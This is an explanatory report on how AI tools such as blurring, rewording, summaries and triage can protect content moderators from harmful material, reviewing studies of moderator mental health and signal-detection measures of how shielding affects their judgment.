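# AI assistance that shields human reviewers from harmful material without degrading their judgment

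## The reviewers, the material and the decisions they make

Content reviewers judge whether a text, an image, a video or an answer from an AI model breaks a rule or is dangerous. They look at material that most of the public never sees, and looking at it can harm them. Software can reduce their exposure by blurring a picture, putting an insult into milder words, replacing a long conversation with a summary, or keeping an item out of the reviewer's queue altogether. But the parts of an item that upset a reviewer are often the parts that determine whether it breaks a rule, so a tool that hides or softens them can also lead the reviewer to a wrong decision.

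### Who reviews, and what they look at

Platform moderators check users' posts against a company's rules and decide whether the posts stay up. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide. Some are platform employees, others work for contractors or pick up tasks on online labour markets, and unpaid volunteers do similar work in communities on Reddit and Twitch. According to Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet*, TikTok has around 40,000 moderators working through outside companies, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has around 15,000.

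Data labellers see much the same material for a different reason. They label examples so that developers can train a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes such as "threat" or "no threat". Think Global Health cites a *Time* investigation that found OpenAI paid outsourced workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to screen sexually violent material involving minors. Red-teamers look for an AI model's weaknesses by trying to make it produce harmful output, so they provoke much of what they have to read. Safety evaluators grade a model's answers, usually against a written scale of harm.

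In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, lists the material as pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm, accidents and animal abuse. Reviewers may also see abusive text, conversations in which someone talks of hurting themselves and, if they review AI models, technical instructions for causing serious damage. They also look more closely than an ordinary viewer would. In one account quoted by Steiger and colleagues, moderators pause a video, rewind it and zoom in to make out what is happening.

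Some of this material, such as a video of a killing, hurts the person who sees it. Other material is dangerous because of what a reader could do with it. Instructions for making a toxin may not trouble a reviewer, but every additional reader raises the chance that someone will use them. Blurring the video protects the reviewer, who can still open the original when the blurred version leaves a doubt, because no one else is harmed by that choice. Hiding the toxin instructions protects everyone else, so a reveal control (a slider, click or hover that brings back some or all of the original) defeats the purpose unless the person using it has clearance to read such material. Child sexual abuse material belongs to both groups, since it distresses the viewer and each further showing wrongs the child again.

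A reviewer usually has to answer several questions about an item. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, designed an image task that asked crowd workers to choose a category (sexual, graphic or safe), say whether the image looked like a photograph of a real person or animal, and decide whether they would approve it for Facebook in the United States. Workers could also give their reasons. A moderator may also have to escalate certain categories of material, for instance to people who report to the police. Shielding can hide the details needed for one of these answers but not another. In a heavily blurred picture, for example, nudity may be obvious even if nobody can tell whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing.

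### Why people still review

Software already makes most removals on the largest platforms. Elton reports that TikTok took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. In the European Union, TikTok made about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to company figures summarized by Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The 5.9% of removals that did involve human review amount to about six million, or roughly 1,600 per moderator over the half year, not counting content that moderators reviewed and left up.

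Across platforms in general, the automated share is lower. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In its running six-month count, 367 platforms reported 3.8 billion decisions, 43% of them fully automated. This figure is a rough guide at best, because platforms fill in the register themselves, and *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) cites earlier work that found inconsistencies in the data and differences in how platforms report automation. Many entries also have nothing to do with disturbing material, since unsafe products and missing consumer information are among the most common categories.

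Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take on work "better-suited to technology", including repetitive reviews of graphic content. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says Meta wants AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), says that by June language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to people.

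Meta and its employees disagree about whether quality has held up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It also reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be true, because average performance across all content can improve while decisions on hard cases get worse, and the employees say human reviewers are essential for those cases.

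Borderline material is hard for people too. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, note that "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" can be neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. They also describe a dataset of mostly implicitly toxic statements on which human annotators reached only moderate agreement. This is a reason both to keep people involved and to avoid treating any single reviewer's verdict as the truth when scoring a tool.

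Changing rules and tactics also create work for people, though less than they used to. A conventional classifier can't detect a new kind of abuse until people have labelled some examples of it. People still decide what the policy should be, but a large language model can read it directly and label examples in bulk. Meta now lists areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams, as better suited to AI.

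When users appeal a moderation decision, Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". According to Verfassungsblog (2024), this wording seems to allow people to supervise at a high level without examining each complaint. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. People mostly appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

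Appeals also include an extreme case of reviewers having too little information. The Appeals Centre, one of the outside bodies, states in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. The Centre cannot independently review the decision without it.

Finally, the classifiers depend on human labels for training and even more for testing. Before it deploys a system, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Kath and colleagues show why such checks matter. Across several datasets, some older language models consistently flagged too little abuse and others too much. If reviewers miss a kind of harm because they worked from blurred or reworded items, developers may train a classifier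 to miss it too, and then test that classifier against labels with the same gap.

Automation reduces the number of items people see, but the remaining ones are not necessarily milder. At Meta, for example, people rather than automated systems handle reports to law enforcement, and those cases are likely to include some of the worst material on its platforms.

### Four shields and what they cost

Filters alter an image or video, such as by blurring it or removing its colour, so that the reviewer sees less detail. Rewording uses a language model to restate abusive text in milder language. Summaries give the reviewer a short account of an item, before the original or in place of it, sometimes with a suggested label and an explanation. In triage, software selects which items reach a person and sets their order.

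All four methods reduce exposure by removing or changing evidence. The texture of a wound may distinguish a real injury from stage make-up. A slur may be the entire violation, and a summary of a long chat can leave out the one message in which a vague wish became a plan. Triage removes the whole item, so a reviewer has no chance to notice a mistake in the triage. Kath and colleagues describe the same problem in the training of classifiers. Language models that had to explain why a text was toxic often cleaned up the toxic expressions, which removed the cues the explanations were meant to supply. In that study, careful prompting, with human-written explanations for comparison, solved the problem.

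Dang and colleagues ask how little information a reviewer can see and still identify an objectionable image correctly. Answering this requires measuring both how reviewers feel and how well they judge.

### Measures of wellbeing

The most common questionnaire is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS. Its standard form lists ten words for pleasant, engaged feelings and ten for unpleasant ones, and the respondent rates each from 1 to 5. Researchers add up the two sets separately to get a positive affect score and a negative affect score, each between 10 and 50. Separate scores are useful because a shield can lower distress without increasing pleasant feelings, and a poorly designed one can make the job more tedious without changing distress.

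The Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE) has twelve items with broader words such as "good", "bad", "pleasant" and "unpleasant", and respondents rate how often they had each feeling over some period. Dang and colleagues planned to use it to measure feelings during the moderation task. They also planned to use a short PANAS to measure feelings at the moment of answering, and another scale to measure emotional exhaustion from the job as a whole.

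Questionnaires that reviewers fill in at the end of a session are of little use for measuring effects over the following week. Researchers measure those effects by counting intrusions (unwanted, involuntary memories of the material), usually from diaries that people keep for some days. Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms that come from seeing or hearing of harm done to others. Scales for it measure how often a person has recently had intrusions, avoided reminders or felt on edge. On the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, for example, people rate how often each of 17 statements was true of them in the past seven days. A high score is a reason for a clinical assessment, not a diagnosis.

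A fall in negative affect scores over months of work is easy to misread. It may mean that the shielding is working, or that the reviewer is becoming desensitized and responds less emotionally after repeated exposure.

### Measures of judgment

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags. Prevalence is the share of items in the queue that are harmful. When prevalence is low, accuracy can stay high even if the catch rate falls sharply.

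Suppose a queue holds 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. The same reviewer works through it once with the originals and once with a shielded view, meaning any version that shows less than the original. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

| | Originals | Shielded view |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught, of 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Harmful items missed | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged, of 900 | 45 | 36 |
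| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.93 | 2.59 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Missed harms double, but accuracy barely changes because nine fewer false alarms almost cancel out ten more misses. A reviewer who flagged nothing would still be 90% accurate. Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, rises from 67% to 69%. A team that tracked only accuracy and precision would conclude that the shield had not worsened reviewers' decisions.

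The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily the person says "harmful". The simplest version of the theory assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of some strength. Impressions from harmless items form one bell curve, impressions from harmful items form another of the same width further up the scale, and the reviewer flags whatever lies above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a higher value means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging. With H for the catch rate, F for the false alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve:

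d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

With the originals, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. With the shielded view, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.04) is −1.751, so d′ drops to 2.59 and c rises to 0.45. The reviewer is less able to tell the items apart (lower d′) and more reluctant to flag (higher c).

These two changes call for different remedies. If the reviewer had kept the old sensitivity and only become cautious enough to bring false alarms down to 4%, the catch rate would have been about 88%. On this model, then, caution accounts for roughly two of the ten extra misses and lost evidence for the other eight. A manager can correct caution by telling the reviewer to flag more readily. At the lower sensitivity, though, getting back to 90 catches would mean about 85 false alarms instead of the original 45, and the only way to avoid the extra false alarms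 is to give the reviewer better evidence.

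## What repeated exposure does to reviewers' health and judgment

Reviewers who see distressing material every day report more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than colleagues who see it rarely. It is less clear how much of that harm comes from the material and how much from other parts of the job, and very few researchers have checked whether exposure makes reviewers' decisions worse. According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), only a few studies, all very recent, have tried to measure or improve reviewers' mental health.

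### Exposure and distress

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry. The high response rate is useful because moderators who felt traumatized may have been more willing to take part in the two earlier surveys that Spence and DeMarco set out to replicate. Those surveys were anonymous and online, so the researchers also could not confirm that every respondent had worked as a moderator.

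The moderators filled in three questionnaires about their mental state. The CORE-10 has ten items on anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm over the past week, and gives a distress score from 0 to 40. The Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale has 17 statements, such as "I often feel sad", and gives a score from 17 to 85. The Short Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale has seven items about recent thoughts and feelings, and a higher score means better wellbeing.

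The moderators scored an average of 10.7 for distress, compared with 4.7 in a study of adults in the general population. Of the moderators, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 28.8% had low wellbeing.

In Spence and DeMarco's study, 28.7% of moderators saw content they found distressing every day. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the role, the researchers found that this group scored about 4.5 points higher on distress than moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Their secondary trauma scores were 8.7 and 8.9 points higher, respectively. Wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scale measures general wellbeing rather than strain from work.

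Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but the two less exposed groups had nearly identical scores. Distress seems to be linked to daily exposure and not to rise steadily at lower frequencies. If that holds up, a shield that spares someone daily exposure could help a good deal, while one that reduces weekly exposure to monthly might do little. Of the 46 daily viewers, 16 still had distress scores in the healthy-to-low range, although the proportion among everyone else was about twice as high.

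Each moderator answered only once, so nobody can tell from these figures whether exposure raised distress. The exposure question also counted only content that the moderator found distressing. Someone who is already anxious may find more of the same queue distressing, while a desensitized moderator who watches violent videos all day could answer "less than monthly". The sample did not include people who had quit because of the work. Moderators with the worst queues may also have had the tightest deadlines, which could have contributed to their distress.

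### What clinicians find

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave mental health questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through a technology company's contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of these, 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression and 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Questionnaires of this kind flag more people than clinicians diagnose.

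The same team then studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 data labellers and technology support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. This time, trained interviewers also assessed everyone. Five of the 19 moderators (26.3%) scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one with current PTSD. Three moderators and none of the comparison group had a current mood disorder. Eleven moderators (57.9%) had suffered major depression in the past, compared with seven of the 26 others (26.9%), though some of those episodes may have come before the job.

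The interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms much higher on average, but the comparison is lopsided because they scored symptoms only for people who had experienced a qualifying trauma, which can include repeatedly viewing such material at work. All 19 moderators met that condition but only one comparison worker did, so nearly everyone in the comparison group scored zero. The two groups did not differ significantly on the self-report PTSD questionnaire. They also did not differ in depression or mood disorders at a follow-up three months later, although with so few people the team could have detected only a large difference.

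The international moderators reported an average of 13 intrusive memories in two weeks. The level of distress caused by the worst of these memories predicted symptoms of PTSD and depression, but the number of memories did not. A trial that only counts intrusive memories could therefore miss a shield's main benefit if the shield makes them less upsetting but not less frequent.

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe case treated by psychiatrists in Barcelona. The patient was a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who had worked as a moderator for five years and had seen material showing sexual assault and child abuse. For a year she had daily panic attacks, along with intrusive images of the material, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She avoided her son and was intensely afraid for his safety. Psychological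 treatment and sertraline, an antidepressant, helped only partly, and most of her symptoms persisted. Her fears matched what she had watched, which makes a link to the work plausible, but one case can't show how often this happens or who is at risk.

### Following moderators over time

Researchers have to measure the same moderators repeatedly to find out whether their psychological health declines. Savio, Balammal and colleagues did this at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025). TaskUs moderators attend resilience training during paid working time. Coaches and licensed mental health professionals run the sessions, where moderators practise skills such as regulating the nervous system and changing their inner speech.

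The researchers surveyed staff four times over 18 months and grouped the answers by each person's time in the job. They had 311 moderators at the first two stages and 131 at the third. The table gives the averages for those 131 on three scores, each of which runs from 10 to 50.

| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in the job | 2.3 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Secondary trauma | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
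| Burnout | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |

Secondary trauma did not change significantly between the first stage and the third. Burnout rose and satisfaction fell, both by small but statistically significant amounts. Savio and colleagues read the flat trauma scores as a sign that the programme may protect moderators. But all the researchers worked for TaskUs, and they had no comparison group. They argue that it would be unethical to withhold support from some moderators for an experiment. Giving everyone the training, but starting some teams a few months later, would partly meet that objection. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits before hiring them, so its moderators may be hardier than most.

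The sample probably leaves out many of the people who struggled, because each of the 311 moderators had to stay long enough to answer a second survey after five to ten months. Judging from the published averages, moderators missing from the third stage already had higher burnout at the second, about 19.4 compared with 17.7 for those who remained. Some of them had joined too late to reach a third survey, and the researchers could not establish how many had left the company. Scores in this group could stay flat because the training works, or because the worst-affected moderators leave and the training does nothing.

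None of these studies sampled red-teamers, whose work *When Testing AI Tests Us* likens to content moderation.

### Content and working conditions

Moderators who view harmful material also deal with quotas, pay, job security and managers, any of which could cause distress on its own. Steiger and colleagues explain the problem with a standard model from occupational health, in which strain is worst when a job demands a lot and gives the worker little control. Volume quotas and accuracy targets raise the demands while reducing control and time for recovery. One moderator quoted in their review felt as much pressure from constant accuracy checks as from a quota.

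In *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and interviewed 15 of them. On the CORE-10 distress questionnaire, 55% reported severe or moderate-to-severe distress, and the group's scores were well above those of moderators in Europe and Asia who had answered it. Interviewees described expired work permits, toxic workplaces, poor pay and company wellness programmes that did not help. According to earlier accounts from the region, moderators work eight to ten hours a day and may not skip an item, however graphic.

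These interviews are strong evidence that conditions matter, but not of how much. The researchers recruited through online groups for moderators, where people with grievances may be overrepresented. The survey also makes it hard to separate the effect of the employer from that of having left the job. Meta moderators were more distressed than TikTok moderators (78% had severe or moderate-to-severe distress, against 47%), and former moderators were more distressed than current ones. But all 49 Meta respondents had left the job, while 44 of the 78 TikTok respondents were still in it. The higher distress among former moderators may therefore reflect lasting harm, as Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude, or something particular to the Meta contracts.

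Gauthier and colleagues come closer to separating the two causes, because their comparison workers had similar incomes, hours and employers. The extra mood disorders among the 19 moderators suggest that the content contributes, although the numbers are very small. But within each sample, the hours per day a moderator spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression symptoms. A poor workplace culture predicted depression in both samples, though not PTSD.

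Hours of exposure may still matter despite this result. Most of these moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, probably because employers capped it, and a narrow range of exposure can hide a real effect. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a stronger link could appear at higher exposure. We can infer little from their result about someone who reviews such material for eight or ten hours a day.

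Some conditions probably make the same content more harmful. In the Gauthier study, international moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms. Non-disclosure agreements, which are common in the industry, restrict such conversations, but people who feel unwell may also withdraw and talk less. Among the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed, those who worried more about confidentiality at work had higher distress and more secondary trauma. In the same company, half of the 89 moderators who had moved over from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing, even though the new job involved more disturbing content.

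A shield acts only on the content, so it doesn't help with problems such as an expired work permit. If it adds clicks or waiting time while the quota stays the same, it makes the job more demanding. An employer could also cancel the benefit by raising the quota because the material now looks milder. But researchers can use a shield to separate the causes. If they assign it at random and keep pay, quotas and management the same, any difference in health must come from what the reviewers saw or from the tool itself.

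### Weaker emotional reactions

Desensitization is the effect on judgment that people mention most. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive* uses the related psychological term affective habituation for the gradual weakening of a response to a stimulus repeated over a fairly short period. Laboratory studies of habituation usually repeat the same stimulus, but reviewers see thousands of different items over months or years, so the results may not apply to them.

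In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, staff recalled that the images upset them at first, but that the feeling faded with repetition until only new kinds of material provoked a strong reaction. One investigator had felt physically sick and light-headed early on, but later would "happily eat sandwiches" while viewing. Reviewers who grow numb may still be harmed. Moderators interviewed by Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, described desensitization and detachment, but also intrusive thoughts.

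An experiment with experienced moderators points the other way. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) tested whether pleasant pictures during breaks would relieve the stress of moderating. They recruited 387 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and screened them for moderation experience. Participants spent about 45 minutes deciding which social media posts to remove. Many of the posts were racist, sexist or threatening. The abstract gives the number of posts as 200, but the methods section gives it as 400. Participants took a 30-second break after every 20 posts. One group saw only the words "Take a break!", another also saw baby animals, and a third saw impressive landscapes. At the end, everyone filled in questionnaires on stress, fatigue and emotional distress.

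Moderators with more than two years' experience reported more fatigue and clearly more distress with both kinds of picture than with the plain break. Among the less experienced, the pictures made no significant difference. Across the whole sample, the experienced moderators also reported more stress (2.54 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and more distress (1.85 against 1.63) than the less experienced. If years of moderating simply made people numb, the experienced moderators should have reported less of both.

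This is evidence against the idea that experienced moderators stop being upset by harmful material, but it is weaker than it looks. Cook and colleagues did not measure anyone's mood beforehand, so the experienced moderators may have been more stressed than the newcomers from the start. A survey error also prevented true random assignment, so participants chose one of three links, and some could have taken part more than once. The difference in fatigue and distress between experienced moderators and newcomers depended on which break they had, and the researchers report no separate test of that difference for the plain break, which is closest to normal work.

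The investigators described desensitization, which concerns the reaction to a single item, but the experiment measured how people felt after a whole session. A reviewer could react less strongly to each post and still finish the day in a worse state than a beginner. Repeated exposure might also affect people in opposite ways. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that rewords hate speech, lists both numbing and heightened sensitivity among the risks but measured neither.

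### When a calmer reviewer decides better

If some reviewers do react less strongly, the effect on their decisions depends on how they had been using the reaction. A reviewer who treats shock as evidence of harm will get a weaker impression from every item once the shock fades. If the reviewer keeps the same cut-off, the catch rate and the false alarm rate will both fall, and the reviewer will look more cautious about flagging. But if the shock fades mainly for harmful items, they become harder to tell apart from harmless ones. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's sensitivity drops.

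Shock can also impair a reviewer's judgment. Steiger and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Bekhtereva and Müller in which unpleasant pictures shown behind a visual task distracted people from it, for longer when the pictures were in colour. A horrified reviewer may look away before noticing the caption that identifies a video as news footage, or may remove a photograph of a war crime because it is hard to look at. A calmer reviewer could make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

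The effect of numbing on judgment also varies with the rule. Many rules are about facts, such as whether a person in the picture is a minor or whether a message names a target and a time. A calm reviewer can establish these at least as well as an upset one. Other rules depend on how an ordinary user would react, for example whether a picture is disturbing enough to need a warning screen. A reviewer who no longer feels anything has lost the most obvious guide, their own reaction, and has to rely on examples or on colleagues who see less of the material.

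All of this is inference, because neither the interviews nor the surveys compare the decisions of desensitized reviewers with those of other reviewers. There is no direct evidence that calmer reviewers make worse or better decisions. No research would support an employer who used signs of distress to judge whether reviewers still "cared enough" to decide well.

### Fatigue and shifting standards

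The case for fatigue is more familiar. In laboratory experiments, people who watch for rare signals over a long period typically detect fewer as time goes on. Reviewing a long queue of mostly harmless posts is much like that task, except that reviewers have to interpret each item and can often set the pace. Steiger and colleagues also cite research in which repeated exposure to highly stressful situations impaired some police officers' memory and thinking, though police officers, unlike moderators, face danger in person.

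Moderators clearly get tired, but there is no measurement of how tiredness affects their decisions. Cook and colleagues could have provided one, because they had a fatigue score for every participant and their laboratory had voted on which posts deserved removal. However, they report no accuracy results. Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching for slower reactions and falling efficiency as signs of strain, with safeguards so that employers cannot trace these signs to individuals. Companies already hold much of the data for a first look. Those that recheck a random sample of decisions could compare error rates in the first and last hours of a shift.

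Unlike fatigue, which should pass after rest, a shift in standards might last. A reviewer who spends months on killings may come to regard a beating as mild, and may start to leave up posts they would once have removed. Two of the law enforcement staff were uneasy about their dulled reactions and linked them to possible changes in their sense of right and wrong. Their worry is the closest thing to direct evidence of such a shift, though it concerns their feelings rather than their decisions.

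Laboratory work makes it plausible that repeated exposure shifts reviewers' judgment. *True and Moral by Repetition* reports that repetition can change how people judge facts and events morally, as well as whether they believe them. But that research concerns repeated statements or descriptions, and a reviewer rarely judges the same item twice. The proportion of harmful items in a queue can also shift a person's threshold without changing their values. To detect real drift, a team would have to slip the same reference items into the queue every few months and see whether reviewers still rated them as severely as before. Comparing a reviewer's removal rates from year to year would not work, because the material changes too.

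### Coming to believe what one reviews

Former moderators told The Verge that the conspiracy theories they reviewed had gradually made them doubt parts of Holocaust history, or doubt that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) report experiments with professional moderators that tested a possible explanation, the illusory truth effect, which is the tendency to find a claim more believable simply because one has seen it before.

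Researchers, some of whom worked for TaskUs or Google, asked 199 TaskUs moderators in India and the Philippines to rate how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. Half the headlines were false. After some unrelated questions, the moderators rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, the original 16 plus 32 new ones. They judged 45.3% of the new headlines to be true, compared with 48.5% of those they had already seen.

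A single earlier viewing raised belief by about three percentage points. This is a small change, but moderators may see popular falsehoods many times, and other research has found that the effect grows with repetition. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines, so the moderators had lowered their threshold for calling a headline true but were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The lower threshold would still cause them to miss more misinformation.

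In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked half of the group to judge how accurate each headline was at the first viewing, instead of how interesting it was. For these moderators, having seen a false headline before no longer made it more believable. The same change of question had worked in large general samples in both countries, where people believed the repeated false headlines slightly less than new ones.

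Moderators who check posts for misinformation already ask whether each claim is accurate, which may protect them from believing it just because they see it repeatedly. Those who check the same posts for nudity, threats or spam don't ask this, and may come to believe the claims. A general warning is probably not enough to protect them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports that telling people some of the information might be false did not significantly change the effect, but cues about whether a particular statement was true or false did. Asking moderators to judge the accuracy of each item would take extra time, but unlike blurring or rewording, it hides none of the evidence.

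These experiments are about factual claims. No comparable experiment has shown that reviewing hate speech makes moderators more hateful, or that reading extremist propaganda persuades them. News headlines are also much milder than the material moderators find hardest, and an hour of rating them for a study differs from years of reviewing in which every decision is tracked.

### Whether less exposure improves decisions

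If repeated exposure impairs judgment, shielding reviewers could offset some of the accuracy lost by obscuring the material. A reviewer who works with blurred images might miss a few details each day but keep better judgment over the years. No published study appears to have shown this. The health surveys and the TaskUs study did not record moderation decisions, so they could not test it.

The headline experiments come closest to isolating the effect of exposure, because the researchers controlled which claims the moderators had seen before. Repetition raised belief in both true and false headlines, so keeping headlines away from the moderators would have made them more sceptical overall but no better at telling true from false.

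Less exposure might also have a drawback. If reviewers get used to familiar material and react strongly only to what is new, as the law enforcement staff described, a reviewer who is normally shielded may be more shaken when a hard case requires viewing the original. That reviewer has also had less practice at interpreting wounds, slang or threats in full detail.

An hour-long experiment cannot show whether shielding helps reviewers' judgment overall, because reviewers lose the hidden detail immediately, while any benefit from lower exposure would take weeks or months to build up. Researchers would need to randomly assign reviewers to shielded or unshielded work for that long, then have everyone judge the same unshielded items with known answers. If the shielded group had higher sensitivity on those items, the shield would have preserved their judgment. Researchers could then compare that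 gain with the harmful items that group missed while shielded.

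## Blurring, greyscale and reveal controls for images and video

Some large platforms give moderators filters for disturbing pictures and video. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) reports that Microsoft released a video moderation tool with a black-and-white mode and an adjustable blur in January 2019. That May, Facebook gave its moderators a settings panel for blurring images and video and muting the sound. Experiments have since found that a heavy blur makes reviewers less accurate if they can't remove it. It is less clear whether filters make reviewers feel better.

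### What each filter removes

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel x columns and y rows away gets the weight

G(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

so nearby pixels count most. The width σ, in pixels, controls how far the averaging reaches. Fine details blend into their surroundings, while shapes much larger than σ survive. For stripes that repeat every λ pixels, the blur keeps a fraction e^(−2π²σ²/λ²) of the contrast between light and dark. Das and colleagues used σ = 7 and σ = 14. At those settings, stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 55% and 9% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 91% and 68%. The letters of an ordinary caption, whose strokes are only a few pixels apart, disappear at either setting.

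Blurring hardly affects the colour of large areas, so a pool of blood stays red. A fixed σ removes more detail from a small picture than from a large one, because the same object covers fewer pixels. Software can avoid this by setting σ in proportion to the picture's height.

Greyscale keeps the brightness of each pixel and discards its colour. Web browsers typically compute it as

Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

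where R, G and B are the red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1. Pure red becomes a dark grey of 0.21, the same as a green of about 0.3, so blood can look like mud or engine oil. Nearly all outlines, textures and captions survive. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, cite research that links colour, and red in particular, with stronger emotional reactions. This is the main argument for greyscale.

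Cartoon rendering redraws each frame with flat areas of colour and simple outlines. Viewers can still follow who does what, but the rendering removes the texture of skin and wounds, along with most of the difference between a photograph and a drawing. In the image task that Dang and colleagues designed, workers had to say whether an image looked like a photograph, which they could hardly have done from a cartoon version.

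A mask covers only the part of the picture that a detection program has marked as harmful, such as a wound or a naked body. The reviewer can still see the setting, the bystanders and any captions, but depends on the program to mask the right things. It may leave a second wound in full view, or cover something harmless that the reviewer may then assume is harmful.

A generative model can also paint a different object into the marked area, such as clean skin in place of a wound. The scene looks complete, so the reviewer has no sign that anything was replaced unless the software marks the change. A reviewer who didn't know could approve a picture of a shooting because the model had replaced the gun with a phone.

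| Filter | What survives | Decisions that need what the filter removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Colour and large shapes | Reading captions, badges or tattoos; estimating a person's age; telling a real injury from make-up |
| Greyscale | Outlines, texture and text | Recognizing blood or bruising; identifying flags and uniforms |
| Cartoon rendering | Outlines and movement | Telling a photograph from a drawing; judging how severe an injury is |
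| Mask | Everything outside the covered area | Confirming that the covered part is harmful, and how harmful |
| Generated replacement | Everything outside the replaced area | Any decision that depends on the replaced object |

The main experiments with reviewers all filtered the whole picture, so they offer little guidance on masks and generated replacements.

### Getting the original back

Das and colleagues tested three controls for revealing a strongly blurred picture. A slider changes the blur across the whole picture, clicking permanently uncovers a small area, and hovering uncovers a small area only while the mouse pointer is over it. A reviewer can click or hover to check a caption or a face without uncovering the wound next to it, whereas the slider reveals both.

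A psychologist on Facebook's resiliency team, quoted by Das and colleagues, argued that just having such settings helps moderators, because it gives them control over what they see and how. Some Facebook moderators could also recognize unsuitable posts from the text, without looking closely at the picture. Access to the filters varies, according to a survey of moderators cited by Lewitzka and colleagues. Meta has published little about how moderators use them, and some moderators feel that these tools stop them from working accurately.

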